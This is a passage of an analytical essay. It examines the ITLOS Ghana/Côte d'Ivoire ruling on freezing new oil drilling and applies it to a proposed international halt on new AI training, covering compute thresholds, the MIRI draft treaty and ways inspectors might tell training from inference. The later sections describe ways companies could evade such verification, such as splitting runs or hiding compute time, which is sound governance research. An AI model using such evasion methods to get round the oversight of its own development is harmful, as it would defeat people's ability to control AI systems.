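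The Special Chamber had weighed the burden on Ghana and its licensees as a whole. In practice, each company's burden depended on contracts the judges had no reason to examine. Yearly approval let Kosmos leave when the work ran out, while a narrow force majeure clause kept Tullow bound to a rig it no longer wanted. Neither government had signed the rig contract, although Ghana's national petroleum corporation was a partner at TEN and may have had to pay a share.

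## What the 2017 judgment did to the order's reasoning

In September 2017, the Special Chamber drew the boundary as an equidistance line and found no reason to adjust it. The line runs about twelve degrees west of due south, and all of Ghana's oil activity had taken place on the Ghanaian side.

In hindsight, the freeze protected a right that Côte d'Ivoire did not have at TEN. That weakens the order's reasoning less than the judges' holding, in the same judgment, that Ghana would not have violated Ivorian rights even if the boundary had favoured Côte d'Ivoire.

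### An unadjusted equidistance line

The judges gave Ghana the kind of line it wanted but unanimously rejected its main argument, that decades of oil licensing amounted to a tacit agreement on the border. The law firm Fietta quotes their view that oil practice, "no matter how consistent it may be", cannot prove such an agreement by itself. Bankes reports their reason, that treating licence limits as a border would penalise states for their caution, which is close to what Côte d'Ivoire had argued. The judges also thought that years of talks about where to put the boundary suggested there wasn't one yet.

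The judges then followed international courts' usual method. They drew a provisional equidistance line, asked whether any circumstance made it unfair, and checked the result against the length of each coast. Côte d'Ivoire's coast curves inward, but the line did not begin to cut off the country's reach into the ocean until 163 nautical miles out, and the judges did not think this serious enough to move the line.

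For the final check, ITLOS compared 139 km of Ghanaian coast with 352 km of Ivorian coast, a ratio of 1 to 2.53. The line divided the sea in front of those coasts, a much larger area than the disputed triangle, into about 65,900 km² for Ghana and 132,800 km² for Côte d'Ivoire, a ratio of 1 to 2.02. The judges considered the two ratios close enough.

The 2017 judgment does not make the freeze a mistake, because a court orders interim measures before it knows who will win, and some of those measures will protect claims that later fail.

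The boundary also depended on the choice of charts, which nobody could have predicted with confidence. According to Bankes, the judges agreed that newer charts would be better, but they wanted the same method for both coasts and relied on an old British chart and a nearly identical French one. If Côte d'Ivoire's calculation was right, using the recent surveys behind its equidistance line would have given it part of the Enyenra deposit.

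The result gives some support to Mensah, who doubted in 2015 that the Ivorian claim would succeed. Even a successful argument about the curve of the coast might not have helped Côte d'Ivoire at TEN. Ghana said its oil work extended only 54.5 nautical miles from the end of the land border, far short of the point where the cut-off began. But one result in Ghana's favour does not show that the judges should have tried to predict the winner.

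### A judgment that creates the boundary

Besides a boundary, Côte d'Ivoire had asked for reparation and a declaration that Ghana had violated Ivorian exclusive rights to the seabed. Under its proposal, Ghana would have to hand over the information it had gathered and pay for lost oil production and any damage to rocks and deposits. The two governments would negotiate the terms, and if they could not agree within six months, the judges would set them.

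Ghana called it absurd to pay for physical changes that Côte d'Ivoire would have made itself to extract the oil. It said Côte d'Ivoire's only possible financial loss was the net revenue from any area that Côte d'Ivoire won. By then, Côte d'Ivoire was asking for money for the kind of damage it had called beyond repair in 2015. But a state can accept money as second best without conceding that it makes up for the damage.

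The two governments agreed that a boundary judgment is declaratory, meaning that it identifies rights that already exist. Côte d'Ivoire concluded that any seabed the judges awarded to it had been Ivorian all along, so Ghana had been drilling there without permission. Ghana rejected that conclusion and pointed out that no international court had held a state liable on this basis for activity in a disputed area.

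In paragraphs 589 to 594, the judges disagreed with both governments. They started from the principle that a state's coast entitles it to the seabed in front of it. Where two states' entitlements overlap, both are valid, and only a decision on the boundary settles which state has priority where. The judges called such a decision "constitutive" because it creates an exclusive right instead of recognising an existing one.

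The judges therefore concluded that a state does not violate its neighbour's sovereign rights by working in an area before a judgment gives it to the neighbour, as long as both states had claimed the area in good faith. They said this would clear Ghana even if some of its activity had been on the Ivorian side.

A rough comparison is an estate that two heirs share until a court divides it. Neither heir was trespassing when they crossed the other's half before the division. If the court instead finds that one of them had owned a field all along, the other had no right to be there.

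A state can know of a rival claim and still act in good faith. The judges found that Ghana knew, or should have known, that Côte d'Ivoire also claimed the area around TEN when Ghana drilled there between January 2009 and August 2014, but this did not change the outcome. So a state can apparently keep drilling after its neighbour objects, provided that it sincerely believes in its own claim. The judges did not explain what would count as bad faith.

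The judges' constitutive view is controversial because a coastal state is supposed to have its seabed rights from the start, without needing a proclamation or a ruling. *A Commentary on the Dispute Concerning the Maritime Delimitation*, by the law of the sea specialists Nicholas Ioannides and Constantinos Yiallourides (British Institute of International and Comparative Law), argues that this view "turns on its head the fundamental axiom" of inherent rights. The judges could answer that both states have rights in the overlap from the start, and that only exclusivity comes later. That answer is coherent, but most of the right's value comes from exclusivity.

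The judges also had little precedent to rely on. They quoted a 2012 decision between Nicaragua and Colombia, in which the International Court of Justice rejected a similar complaint because no boundary had existed before its judgment. In the quoted passage, the court did not call a boundary judgment constitutive or mention good faith.

The rule is easier to defend on practical grounds. Without it, a state that lost part of a disputed area would have acted unlawfully in everything it had done there, including seismic surveys, however reasonable its claim had been. But as Bankes notes, the judges did not need to settle the point, because all of Ghana's activity at TEN had taken place on its own side of the boundary. He finds the ruling surprisingly broad and is not sure it is consistent with paragraphs 88 to 90 of the 2015 order, where the same judges had described how Ghana's work threatened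 Ivorian rights.

### Compensation that Ghana might never have owed

In 2015 the judges treated lost oil revenue as a harm Ghana could repair by paying compensation. Under the 2017 rule, Ghana might not have had to pay, even if the boundary had put the whole TEN field on the Ivorian side. By Tullow's output figures, the field produced roughly 19 million barrels between August 2016 and the judgment, worth close to US$1 billion before costs at US$50 a barrel. But Ghana would have produced that oil before the judgment and under a claim made in good faith, so it would not have violated any Ivorian right or owed reparation for a violation.

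An accountant could still have calculated the loss exactly, but Côte d'Ivoire would have had no clear right to the money. That makes the lost revenue look much more like irreparable prejudice and strengthens the argument for stopping production as well as drilling.

The compensation that the judges had in mind in 2015 was also uncertain because it depended partly on whether Ghana would object to their jurisdiction. In 2017 they held that the special agreement between the two states covered the boundary but not claims of wrongdoing. They could rule on the Ivorian claim only because Ghana had argued against it without objecting to their jurisdiction. If Ghana had objected, Côte d'Ivoire would probably have needed to start a separate case.

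Ghana gained from this change of position. In 2015 it resisted a suspension by arguing that damages would be enough, and in 2017 it denied that it owed any. When Mensah defended the freeze, he counted possible reparations among the protections for Côte d'Ivoire. He later joined a judgment under which those reparations might never have been due.

The judges did not return to their 2015 statement about compensation when they laid down the new rule. Bankes doubts that the two decisions are consistent, which comes close to the objection, but he does not develop it or apply it to oil revenue. Van Logchem (2019), in *The Rights and Obligations of States in Disputed Maritime Areas*, writes that the judgment "raises some fundamental questions" about what a state may do alone in disputed waters. Before the case, he thought it fairly certain that a state could not lawfully cause irreparable prejudice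 there. He asks whether the judges have since blurred the line between lawful and unlawful conduct.

Jin-Hyun Paik, one of the five judges, offered a partial answer in his separate opinion on the judgment. He suggested that a state in Côte d'Ivoire's position might still claim compensation for unjust enrichment, a gain that someone has no right to keep even if they did nothing wrong in making it. For example, an heir who sells timber from a shared estate may owe the other heir part of the price without having trespassed.

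Paik mentioned this only as a possibility and cited no case in which it had worked. Ghana could have replied that its gain was not unjust because it had its own entitlement to the seabed when it pumped the oil. Côte d'Ivoire would have answered that an overlapping entitlement did not justify keeping all the proceeds, but its advisers in 2015 could not have relied on winning that argument.

The 2017 rule is consistent with the ban on new drilling. Under the rule, Ghana's drilling could not violate Ivorian rights before the judgment, but it could still prejudice them irreparably. A well drilled in 2015, even lawfully, could have permanently altered seabed that Côte d'Ivoire would own in 2017. Article 290 lets a court preserve rights during a case without first finding that anyone has broken the law.

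On this reading, the 2017 rule makes interim measures more important, because a state that cannot count on compensation afterwards has to get the court to stop the work beforehand.

The judges still had reason to refuse a full suspension, because their concerns about Ghana's investment and neglected equipment did not depend on whether Ghana would later pay compensation. They could have protected the revenue without stopping any rig by asking Ghana to promise to hand over its net income from any area it lost, or to keep the money in a blocked account until the judgment. They had already recorded a similar promise about information. A binding promise to pay would have avoided the problem with the 2017 rule, because Ghana would have owed the money under the promise.

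### The duty not to hamper an agreement

Côte d'Ivoire also relied on Article 83(3) of the Convention, which requires states to seek interim arrangements and not to "jeopardize or hamper" a final agreement. The judges held that these duties last from the start of a boundary dispute until an agreement or judgment settles it. They treated both as obligations of conduct, so a state has to make a proper effort but is not liable simply because the effort fails.

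Côte d'Ivoire read the article as a ban on all oil work without the neighbour's consent. It argued that such work causes hostility and gives the drilling state facts it can later use to support its claim. Ghana replied that the Convention's drafters had chosen not to impose a moratorium. It also said that its oil activity was itself the status quo, after decades without Ivorian opposition.

The judges rejected the complaint about interim arrangements. Côte d'Ivoire had only asked Ghana to stop, and they held that it could not blame Ghana for failing to negotiate an arrangement that nobody had proposed. This seems a little harsh, since a request to stop could have started a negotiation, but Côte d'Ivoire could easily have suggested sharing the revenue or limiting the work to surveys.

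The judges gave two reasons for finding that Ghana had not hampered an agreement. Ghana had eventually suspended its activities to comply with the 2015 order, and it had worked only in an area that the judgment awarded to it. The location mattered because Côte d'Ivoire had asked for a ruling on what Ghana did "in the Ivorian maritime area", and Ghana had done nothing there.

Bankes rejects the argument about the suspension because Ghana's duty began years before the order, so obeying the order in 2015 could not show that Ghana had respected the duty in 2012. He attributes the problem over location to a "drafting slip" by Côte d'Ivoire, which he thinks otherwise had a good case. He accepts that the slip limited the judges, because a court should not grant a party more than it asked for.

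The argument about location is therefore a defensible reading of the Ivorian request, but a poor guide to what the duty requires. Côte d'Ivoire had pointed out that the arbitrators in the 2007 Guyana–Suriname case found Guyana responsible over a well in waters they awarded to Guyana. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the constitutive rule. If a judgment creates the boundary, the waters around TEN did not yet belong exclusively to Ghana during the negotiations, and their later award to Ghana cannot show that Ghana behaved properly at the time.

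The judges added that it would have been "preferable" if Ghana had agreed to Côte d'Ivoire's earlier request to suspend its oil activities. This can be reconciled with the 2015 order, in which they refused a full suspension as an undue burden, because the burden depended on when Ghana stopped. Côte d'Ivoire had asked it to stop in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and in the first two of those years Ghana and Tullow had not yet committed most of the money for TEN.

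The remark had no legal effect. Ghana had refused the requests, and the order let it use the wells that Tullow drilled in the meantime. If Ghana had stopped in 2009, it would have had no such wells for the court to exempt.

### Judge Paik's objection

Paik wrote that he voted with his colleagues on Article 83(3) only because the Ivorian request referred to the "Ivorian maritime area". He found their reasons unconvincing and thought Ghana had broken its duty.

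Paik would ask whether a state's conduct endangered the process of reaching an agreement, considering what it did, where, when and how. He would treat permanent physical change to the seabed as one factor, not a fixed threshold, since even a survey can cause serious tension between neighbours. He also warned against borrowing the 2015 order's test. Interim measures preserve rights until a judgment, while Article 83(3) is meant to help the parties reach an agreement, so conduct that threatens one aim may not threaten the other.

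Paik counted at least 30 drilling operations between 2010 and 2014, while the two governments were negotiating. Some were very close to the line Ghana claimed, and Ghana apparently gave no notice of them. He accepted that Ghana had long had reason to think Côte d'Ivoire consented, but he thought Ghana should have known of the dispute by February 2009, when Côte d'Ivoire proposed a different boundary. Ghana then increased its drilling despite repeated requests to stop.

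In Paik's view, neither the later suspension nor the final boundary could excuse this. The duty requires restraint while ownership is undecided, so a state that fails to show it breaches the duty, whoever eventually gets the area. His reasoning is more convincing than the majority's, because a government needs to know what the law requires when it decides whether to drill, not after a judgment years later.

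Paik's evidence that the drilling actually harmed the negotiations is weaker. He conceded that Côte d'Ivoire had not fully shown what effect the drilling had, and that the minutes of the ten meetings gave no clear indication either way. He inferred that Ghana's huge investment must have left it little room to compromise. That is plausible, but Ghana was also insisting that the talks were only meant to formalise an existing border, and it might have been just as inflexible if it had drilled no wells. Paik's conclusion is better supported if the duty is to show restraint, since Ghana plainly showed very little.

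Mensah took the opposite view in his own opinion. He agreed with the finding that Ghana had done nothing to hamper an agreement, and pointed out that all of Ghana's activity was in waters now attributed to it.

Paik thought the constitutive rule made Article 83(3) more important. Under that rule, a state that drills in good faith no longer has to fear liability for violating its neighbour's sovereign rights, so he saw the article as the only reliable legal limit on what the state does before a judgment. He wrote that the judges' decision to excuse drilling on this scale had sent "a wrong signal" to states deciding what to do in disputed waters.

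The incentive he feared is real but limited. A government that drills in a disputed area may not have to pay damages, but it and its oil companies can still lose the field. An investor might therefore refuse to fund an expensive production system until the boundary is settled. That risk did not stop Tullow, which drilled at TEN for years after Côte d'Ivoire challenged the line.

### Somalia and Kenya

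In 2021, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) adopted the 2017 rule in a case between Somalia and Kenya. Somalia had complained about surveys and drilling Kenya had authorised in oil blocks off their coasts. It wanted Kenya to stop and to hand over technical data from any area the court gave to Somalia, but it did not insist on compensation for past activity.

The ICJ (2021) quoted the passage from paragraph 592 about good-faith activity before a judgment and rejected Somalia's claim, finding no evidence that Kenya had made its claims in bad faith. The rule was needed here, unlike in the Ghanaian case, because Kenya may have carried out some of its activities in waters that the ICJ was now giving to Somalia.

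The ICJ also applied the rule more widely. The Special Chamber had been discussing the continental shelf, but Somalia's complaint included its sovereignty over the territorial sea, the belt of water closest to the coast, and the ICJ used the same rule for both. The ICJ endorsed the result more clearly than the theory behind it, since in that passage it did not use the word "constitutive" or repeat the argument that a boundary judgment gives one entitlement priority over another.

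Ioannides and Yiallourides treat the ruling as an endorsement of the constitutive view and regret it. They criticise the ICJ for leaving good faith so vague. Kenya had marked out oil blocks across the whole disputed area, some well beyond an equidistance line, and Ioannides and Yiallourides find it hard to see why this was not a sign of bad faith. Their criticism has force, because almost everything now depends on the good-faith condition. If a court presumes good faith unless the complaining state disproves it, very few governments are likely to fail the test.

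The ICJ used the 2017 judgment's definition of the period covered by the duty in Article 83(3). It dated the dispute from 2009 and considered only Kenya's actions after that. It found that awarding oil blocks and surveying were temporary activities, and that Somalia had not shown that they hampered an agreement. Drilling was different because it could permanently alter the marine environment and change the status quo between the two states.

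Somalia lost because the ICJ could not say with enough certainty, on the evidence, that Kenya had permanently changed the seabed in the disputed area. A Kenyan government map showed four wells drilled after 2009, all far south of the line Somalia claimed. Two company documents mentioned core drilling in one disputed block but did not give the exact drilling location. For another block, Somalia had no proof that the planned drilling ever happened.

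The ICJ also considered that the two states had negotiated in 2014, and that Kenya had suspended its activities in 2016 and offered interim arrangements. This reasoning resembles the Special Chamber's argument about Ghana's suspension, but Kenya's conduct was better evidence of cooperation. Ghana stopped new drilling because a binding order required it, and it offered Côte d'Ivoire no interim arrangement.

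The ICJ kept more of the older distinction between drilling and surveys than Paik wanted, but avoided part of the problem he had identified. The court asked whether Kenya had drilled in the disputed area, and did not excuse any activity on the ground that the seabed turned out to be Kenya's. BIICL's commentary interprets the judgment as accepting that unilateral drilling would breach Article 83(3) if it caused permanent harm, but calls the court's treatment of the duty "lax" and repeats Paik's warning about the signal to other states.

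### Ghana's boundary with Togo

Ghana is now in another maritime boundary dispute, with Togo, its eastern neighbour. According to Premium Times' *Ghana seeks international arbitration to settle maritime dispute with Togo*, Togolese authorities stopped two Ghanaian seismic survey ships in December 2017 and early 2018, a few months after the judgment against Côte d'Ivoire. The two governments set up a joint technical committee but could not agree on the method, the coordinates or how to read the charts. Togo rejected a line that Ghana proposed in 2021.

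On 20 February 2026 Ghana announced that it had notified Togo of its decision to go to arbitration under the Convention. Capital FM's *Ghana files for arbitration over long-standing maritime boundary dispute with Togo* (2026) quotes a government spokesman, Felix Kwakye Ofosu, as saying that Ghana wanted to keep incidents between the two countries' institutions from escalating. According to the article, the arbitration was likely to take several years.

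Al Jazeera's *غانا تلجأ للتحكيم الدولي لحل نزاعها البحري مع توغو* reports that Ghana relies on a traditional line that both sides have historically respected, while Togo says that nobody has ever formally drawn a boundary. Ghana lost the same kind of argument against Côte d'Ivoire in 2017, and oil licences alone are unlikely to prove a tacit agreement this time. The ordinary equidistance method could still give Ghana a favourable line, as it did in that case.

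According to Premium Times, the two governments agreed to coordinate patrols, fishing, research and "non-invasive exploration" in the area, which Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire did not manage to do. This is close to the practical interim arrangement that Article 83(3) encourages, and it allows the kind of exploration that courts have tolerated. If either state starts drilling before the arbitrators rule, the other will have a stronger reason to seek interim measures quickly than Côte d'Ivoire had in 2015, because it can no longer assume that a favourable judgment will bring compensation for the oil.

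## Where a halt on new AI training would draw its line

The freeze applied to wells that Ghana's contractors had not begun by 25 April 2015. That boundary was fairly clear, apart from the argument over well Nt07. A halt on new AI training that lets people keep using existing models would also need a boundary, but it would be harder to draw because a company can copy a model, retrain it and release it again under the same name.

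### How a company makes and runs a model

The models behind AI chatbots are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. A company sets these numbers through training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts pieces of text from a huge collection, and software adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Pre-training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can take months. During the run, the company saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so it can stop and later resume from the latest one.

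The next stage is post-training, in which the company may fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. It may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the parameters to favour whatever succeeded. The company then deploys the model, making it available to users. Each use of the model is called inference and normally leaves the parameters unchanged. The company can return to post-training at any time and replace the deployed model with an improved version.

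Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on only a few (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). This is the main practical reason to limit training rather than use, because a government can find a building that holds 100,000 chips much more easily than it can find everyone who runs a copy of a model.

### Limits counted in operations

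In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More recent proposals use a compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California drafted a full treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want governments to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. Their draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as well as pre-training. It sets different limits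 for new models and for further training of existing models.

| Operations in the run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

The top limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues wanted it below the level at which they expected danger, with a margin for better training methods. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

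Anyone training in the middle range would first have to give an international technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the number of operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could make exceptions, even above the top limit, for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. This is much closer supervision than the Special Chamber imposed on Ghana, which monitored its own wells.

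Existing models would stay in use. Scher and colleagues want to preserve their benefits, and they also doubt that a ban on using them could work. In mid-2025 they counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers had published the weights of many, so anyone could already have a copy. Governments could not take those copies back, but they could try to stop people from using large amounts of computation to improve them.

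Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, keeps the same division in his 2026 paper. He would permit inference on existing systems because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could greatly speed up AI research or if someone could modify it to cause a catastrophe. He argues that once a company has trained such a model, governments would have to monitor inference as well, even on small clusters.

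A company could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, so deletion would not solve the problem. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many chips. Whether a halt can safely spare existing models therefore depends on which models exist on the cut-off date. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously threaten the agreement through inference alone. Governments would need to repeat that assessment for the models companies had deployed by the time a halt began.

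*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10²⁵ operations only as an example of an initial limit, ten times the one in the draft treaty. It proposes that an expert panel revise the limit regularly. If a model reached a given test score with less computation than earlier models had needed, the panel could lower the limit to match. Most of the paper's enforcement methods come from work at Barnett's institute, so the agreement between these proposals is weaker evidence than if they had been developed independently.

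### Three pieces of work on the cut-off date

Suppose a halt takes effect when a company has three projects. It has completed 60 per cent of a training run planned at 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It is about to fine-tune a deployed model, which will take 5 × 10²² operations. It has also planned, but not begun, a larger run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The dispute over "new drilling" suggests two ways to classify this work, if changing a model's parameters is like cutting rock and a partly trained model is like an unfinished well. This is only an analogy. The Special Chamber was interpreting an order about the seabed, and Scher and colleagues took the precedents for their compute limits from arms control, including a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

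| Work | Côte d'Ivoire's reading | The reading the judges accepted | Limits in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the run that is 60 per cent complete | Allowed if the chips were running it on the cut-off date | Allowed | Banned, because it is already 30 times over the top limit |
| Fine-tune the deployed model | Banned, because this training was not under way | Allowed, because the model already existed | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
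| Begin the larger run | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Under Côte d'Ivoire's reading, the first result would depend on whether the run happened to be down on the cut-off date. Large runs sometimes stop when equipment fails, and engineers restart them from a checkpoint. Restarting a run that was down on that date would count as new training, just as Côte d'Ivoire said that resuming work on Nt07 was new drilling.

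A more serious weakness of the reading the judges accepted is that it states no limit on further work once a well exists. If the same rule applied to AI, the company could load the parameters of its deployed model, train them for another 2 × 10²⁶ operations and call this further work on an existing model. It could also begin a hundred short runs the day before the halt, save a checkpoint from each and finish them later. The rule would restrain an AI company much less than it restrained Tullow, because a training run can be started in minutes, whereas starting a shallow well requires an expensive rig.

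A halt might allow or forbid training according to its purpose. Ghana defended the later drilling before ITLOS as production and maintenance work, and by analogy a company could fine-tune a model to fix a fault but not to give it new abilities. However, the judges did not make purpose a condition, and the distinction would be hard to apply to AI, because training that corrects a model's programming mistakes also makes it better at programming.

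A compute threshold avoids most of these problems because it limits the amount of training, regardless of when the training began. It is also less restrictive for small projects. Under the draft treaty, a university could freely train a new model with 10²¹ operations, but a halt based on either reading of "new drilling" would prevent it.

The draft treaty is less clear about a smaller unfinished run. Suppose a company has completed 60 per cent of a run planned at 8 × 10²³ operations when the treaty takes effect. Treated as a single run, it is below the top limit and could continue with approval. But the draft also treats any training of an AI created before the treaty as post-training. If the partly trained model counts as such an AI, the remaining 3.2 × 10²³ operations exceed the post-training limit of 10²³, and the company has to stop. The drafters would need to specify when a model in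 training starts to count as an AI.

The draft sets its limits for each run, so a company might divide a large piece of post-training into many smaller ones. Inspectors could refuse to approve an obvious series of runs that each exceed 10²² operations, but runs below that size need no approval.

A definition that combines a cut-off date with a running total of computation would deal with both problems. Training would count as new once a company had used more than a set number of operations to change a model's parameters since that date. The total would have to carry over to copies of the model, or a company could reset it by copying the files. It would not matter whether a run was under way on the cut-off date or what the company called the run. With a limit of 10²³ operations, the company in the example could go ahead with its fine-tuning but could not finish its large run.

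The running total would need a reliable starting point. The draft treaty requires governments to register their large clusters of chips within 120 days. A similar register of models and unfinished training runs, listing the operations already performed for each, would provide that starting point, as a list of wells and their depths could have done for the Special Chamber in 2015.

### Better models without large training runs

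A halt defined in this way would still let AI systems improve, partly through post-training below the limit. A further 10²³ operations would add only 0.2 per cent to the computation used to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵. The improvement could be disproportionately large, however, because post-training can concentrate on a few valuable skills. Scher and colleagues see a major risk to their treaty in innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, especially because governments might get little warning.

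A company can also improve a system by connecting a model to a search engine, letting it run the programs it writes, or dividing a long task among several copies. These methods are not training because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. The draft treaty's definition of the methods used to create frontier models explicitly excludes techniques such as prompting, which means changing the instructions a model receives.

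Scher and colleagues recognise that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on an important test, and they want the technical body to watch for this. But the draft treaty lets the body test models that come from declared training within the limits. A model that predates the treaty and receives no further training seems to fall outside that power, even if new tools have made it far more useful. Extending the power to any widely used model would be simple, and governments could adjust the training limits more easily if they knew what the old models could now do.

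More inference can also improve results. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a user can often get a better answer by paying for more computation. Scher and colleagues point to OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024, as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference if more of it made existing models dangerous. He adds that if dangerous results required a great deal of computation, they might be possible only in large data centres that inspectors were already watching. That would help only if the inspectors monitored what the models were doing as well as checking for training.

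The figures in these proposals measure how quickly the training computation needed for a given level of ability falls. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a factor of three each year. Barnett cites estimates published between 2024 and 2026 that range from a factor of three to 60. These figures show how quickly a fixed threshold could become too generous, but not how much a particular deployed model gains from tools or longer reasoning.

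At the lowest rate, after one year a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model about as capable as one that had originally taken 3 × 10²⁴, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the highest rate, reaching that point would take only about three months, and after a year the permitted run would match an original run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An expert panel that met once a year could keep up with the lowest rate but would act far too late if the highest were right.

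Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Repeated improvements would eventually let people train dangerous models on small clusters that no government monitors, and perhaps on home computers.

The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread a training run across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

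Restricting research goes much further than the freeze, which did not stop Ghana from studying the seabed. Ghana could not pump oil from undrilled rock however much it learned about the geology, so the drilling ban remained effective. In AI, a better method can replace a good deal of computation, so a halt that left research alone would probably have to keep lowering its computation threshold. A restriction on research would also be much harder to enforce than a limit on data centres, since a few researchers with ordinary computers might make an important discovery. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend it only because they think a long halt would fail without it.

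### How inspectors could tell training from inference

The same chips can switch between training a model and answering users' questions within a day. A data centre uses a lot of power for either task, so an inspector outside the building could not tell which one it was doing, just as an observer at sea could not tell drilling a well from completing one at TEN.

The draft treaty would first move large clusters into declared facilities that inspectors could enter. It defines a large cluster as one with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about US$500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They consider two years impractical for anyone trying to train a banned model in secret.

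The lower limit on post-training would be harder to enforce. At the same speed, 16 chips would reach that limit, 10²³ operations, in about ten weeks. A small group could therefore exceed it by further training a model whose weights are already published, without owning enough chips to attract an inspection. The work would still be illegal, but the authorities would probably need an informant or some other lead to discover it.

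Inside a declared facility, the best way to separate training from answering users is through the connections between chips. When a company trains a model on many chips, the chips must keep exchanging corrections to its parameters, and for a very large model each full exchange may involve about a terabyte of data. An answer to a user is usually a few thousand bytes of text. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could run a model for users, but the groups could not efficiently train one together.

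Inspectors could impose this limit with fairly small changes to existing equipment and without seeing anyone's code, but they would need to visit the facility and make sure nobody added faster cables. The method would be good at preventing a frontier run that needs tens of thousands of chips. It would be much less useful against smaller runs, because at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 128 H100s would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ operations in about nine days, and 10²⁴ in three months.

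Reinforcement learning could weaken the method further. Much of its computation is inference, in which the model attempts tasks, and only the later adjustment of parameters is training. One group of chips could adjust the parameters while other groups generated attempts and sent them over as text. The developer would have to send the updated parameters back to the other groups, and slow connections would hinder this but might not prevent it. Better methods for training across distant sites would cause the same kind of problem on a larger scale, and Barnett notes that leading AI companies still publish research on them.

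Inspectors could also check a data centre's records. The operator would declare what each chip had been doing, and inspectors would rerun a sample of that work to see whether it gave the same results. The operator would then try to show that any unexplained chip time was too short for a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult, partly because rival governments would need a computing facility they all trusted to repeat the work without leaking secrets.

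At the speed used above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, or about 0.03 per cent of its computing time in a year. A developer can save a run and resume it later, so those hours could be spread over many nights. To rule out a banned run from the records alone, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.97 per cent of the chips' time in the year. Occasional visits would be of little use, which is why the draft treaty calls for continuous monitoring on site.

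Power measurements are less promising. Training and inference may produce different patterns of electricity use, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could probably disguise them from inspectors. Temporary access to the code would help, since inspectors could first learn what patterns training and inference produce on that equipment.

A better future option is a secure processor attached to each chip, which could record the chip's activity or block its connections to unapproved chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they warned that most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. Barnett's 2026 paper similarly says that monitoring mechanisms have to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments.

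With current methods, inspectors with full access to a declared data centre could be fairly confident that nobody was using it for a new frontier training run. They could be much less confident about post-training, especially within a single group of chips. Their confidence would also depend on whether governments had declared all their chips. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty below 100.

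The draft treaty would require operators to switch off chips if inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing. Inspectors can verify that a chip has no power much more easily than what it is computing. But chips that are switched off also stop serving users, so if monitoring failed widely, a halt meant to spare existing models would shut many of them down.

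## Whether the reasons for the drilling order hold for AI

A government could copy the order's design, banning new training while allowing continued use of existing models, even if the judges' reasons for that design did not apply to AI. Those reasons concerned permanent damage, compensation, the danger of stopping and the lack of proof that continuing was dangerous. Some are stronger for AI than for oil, and others are weaker.

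### Damage that nobody can reverse

A training run changes a model's parameters. When the run ends, the company can delete the parameters and use the chips for something else. Described this way, training is more like the Turkish seismic survey of 1976, which left nothing behind on the seabed, than like drilling, which changes the rock.

That comparison fails because a model can be copied, and nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Barnett points out that even with tamper-proof logs of the whole run, someone might recover the parameters through a side-channel attack, which means inferring what a chip is processing from physical traces such as its power use. The company could do this more easily than an outsider. Barnett considers developing a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

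Training a model is permanent in a different way from drilling a well. Anyone who inspected a well could confirm that it had altered the rock. Even if a company had deleted its model, other governments could not be sure of it and would still have to plan as if a copy survived.

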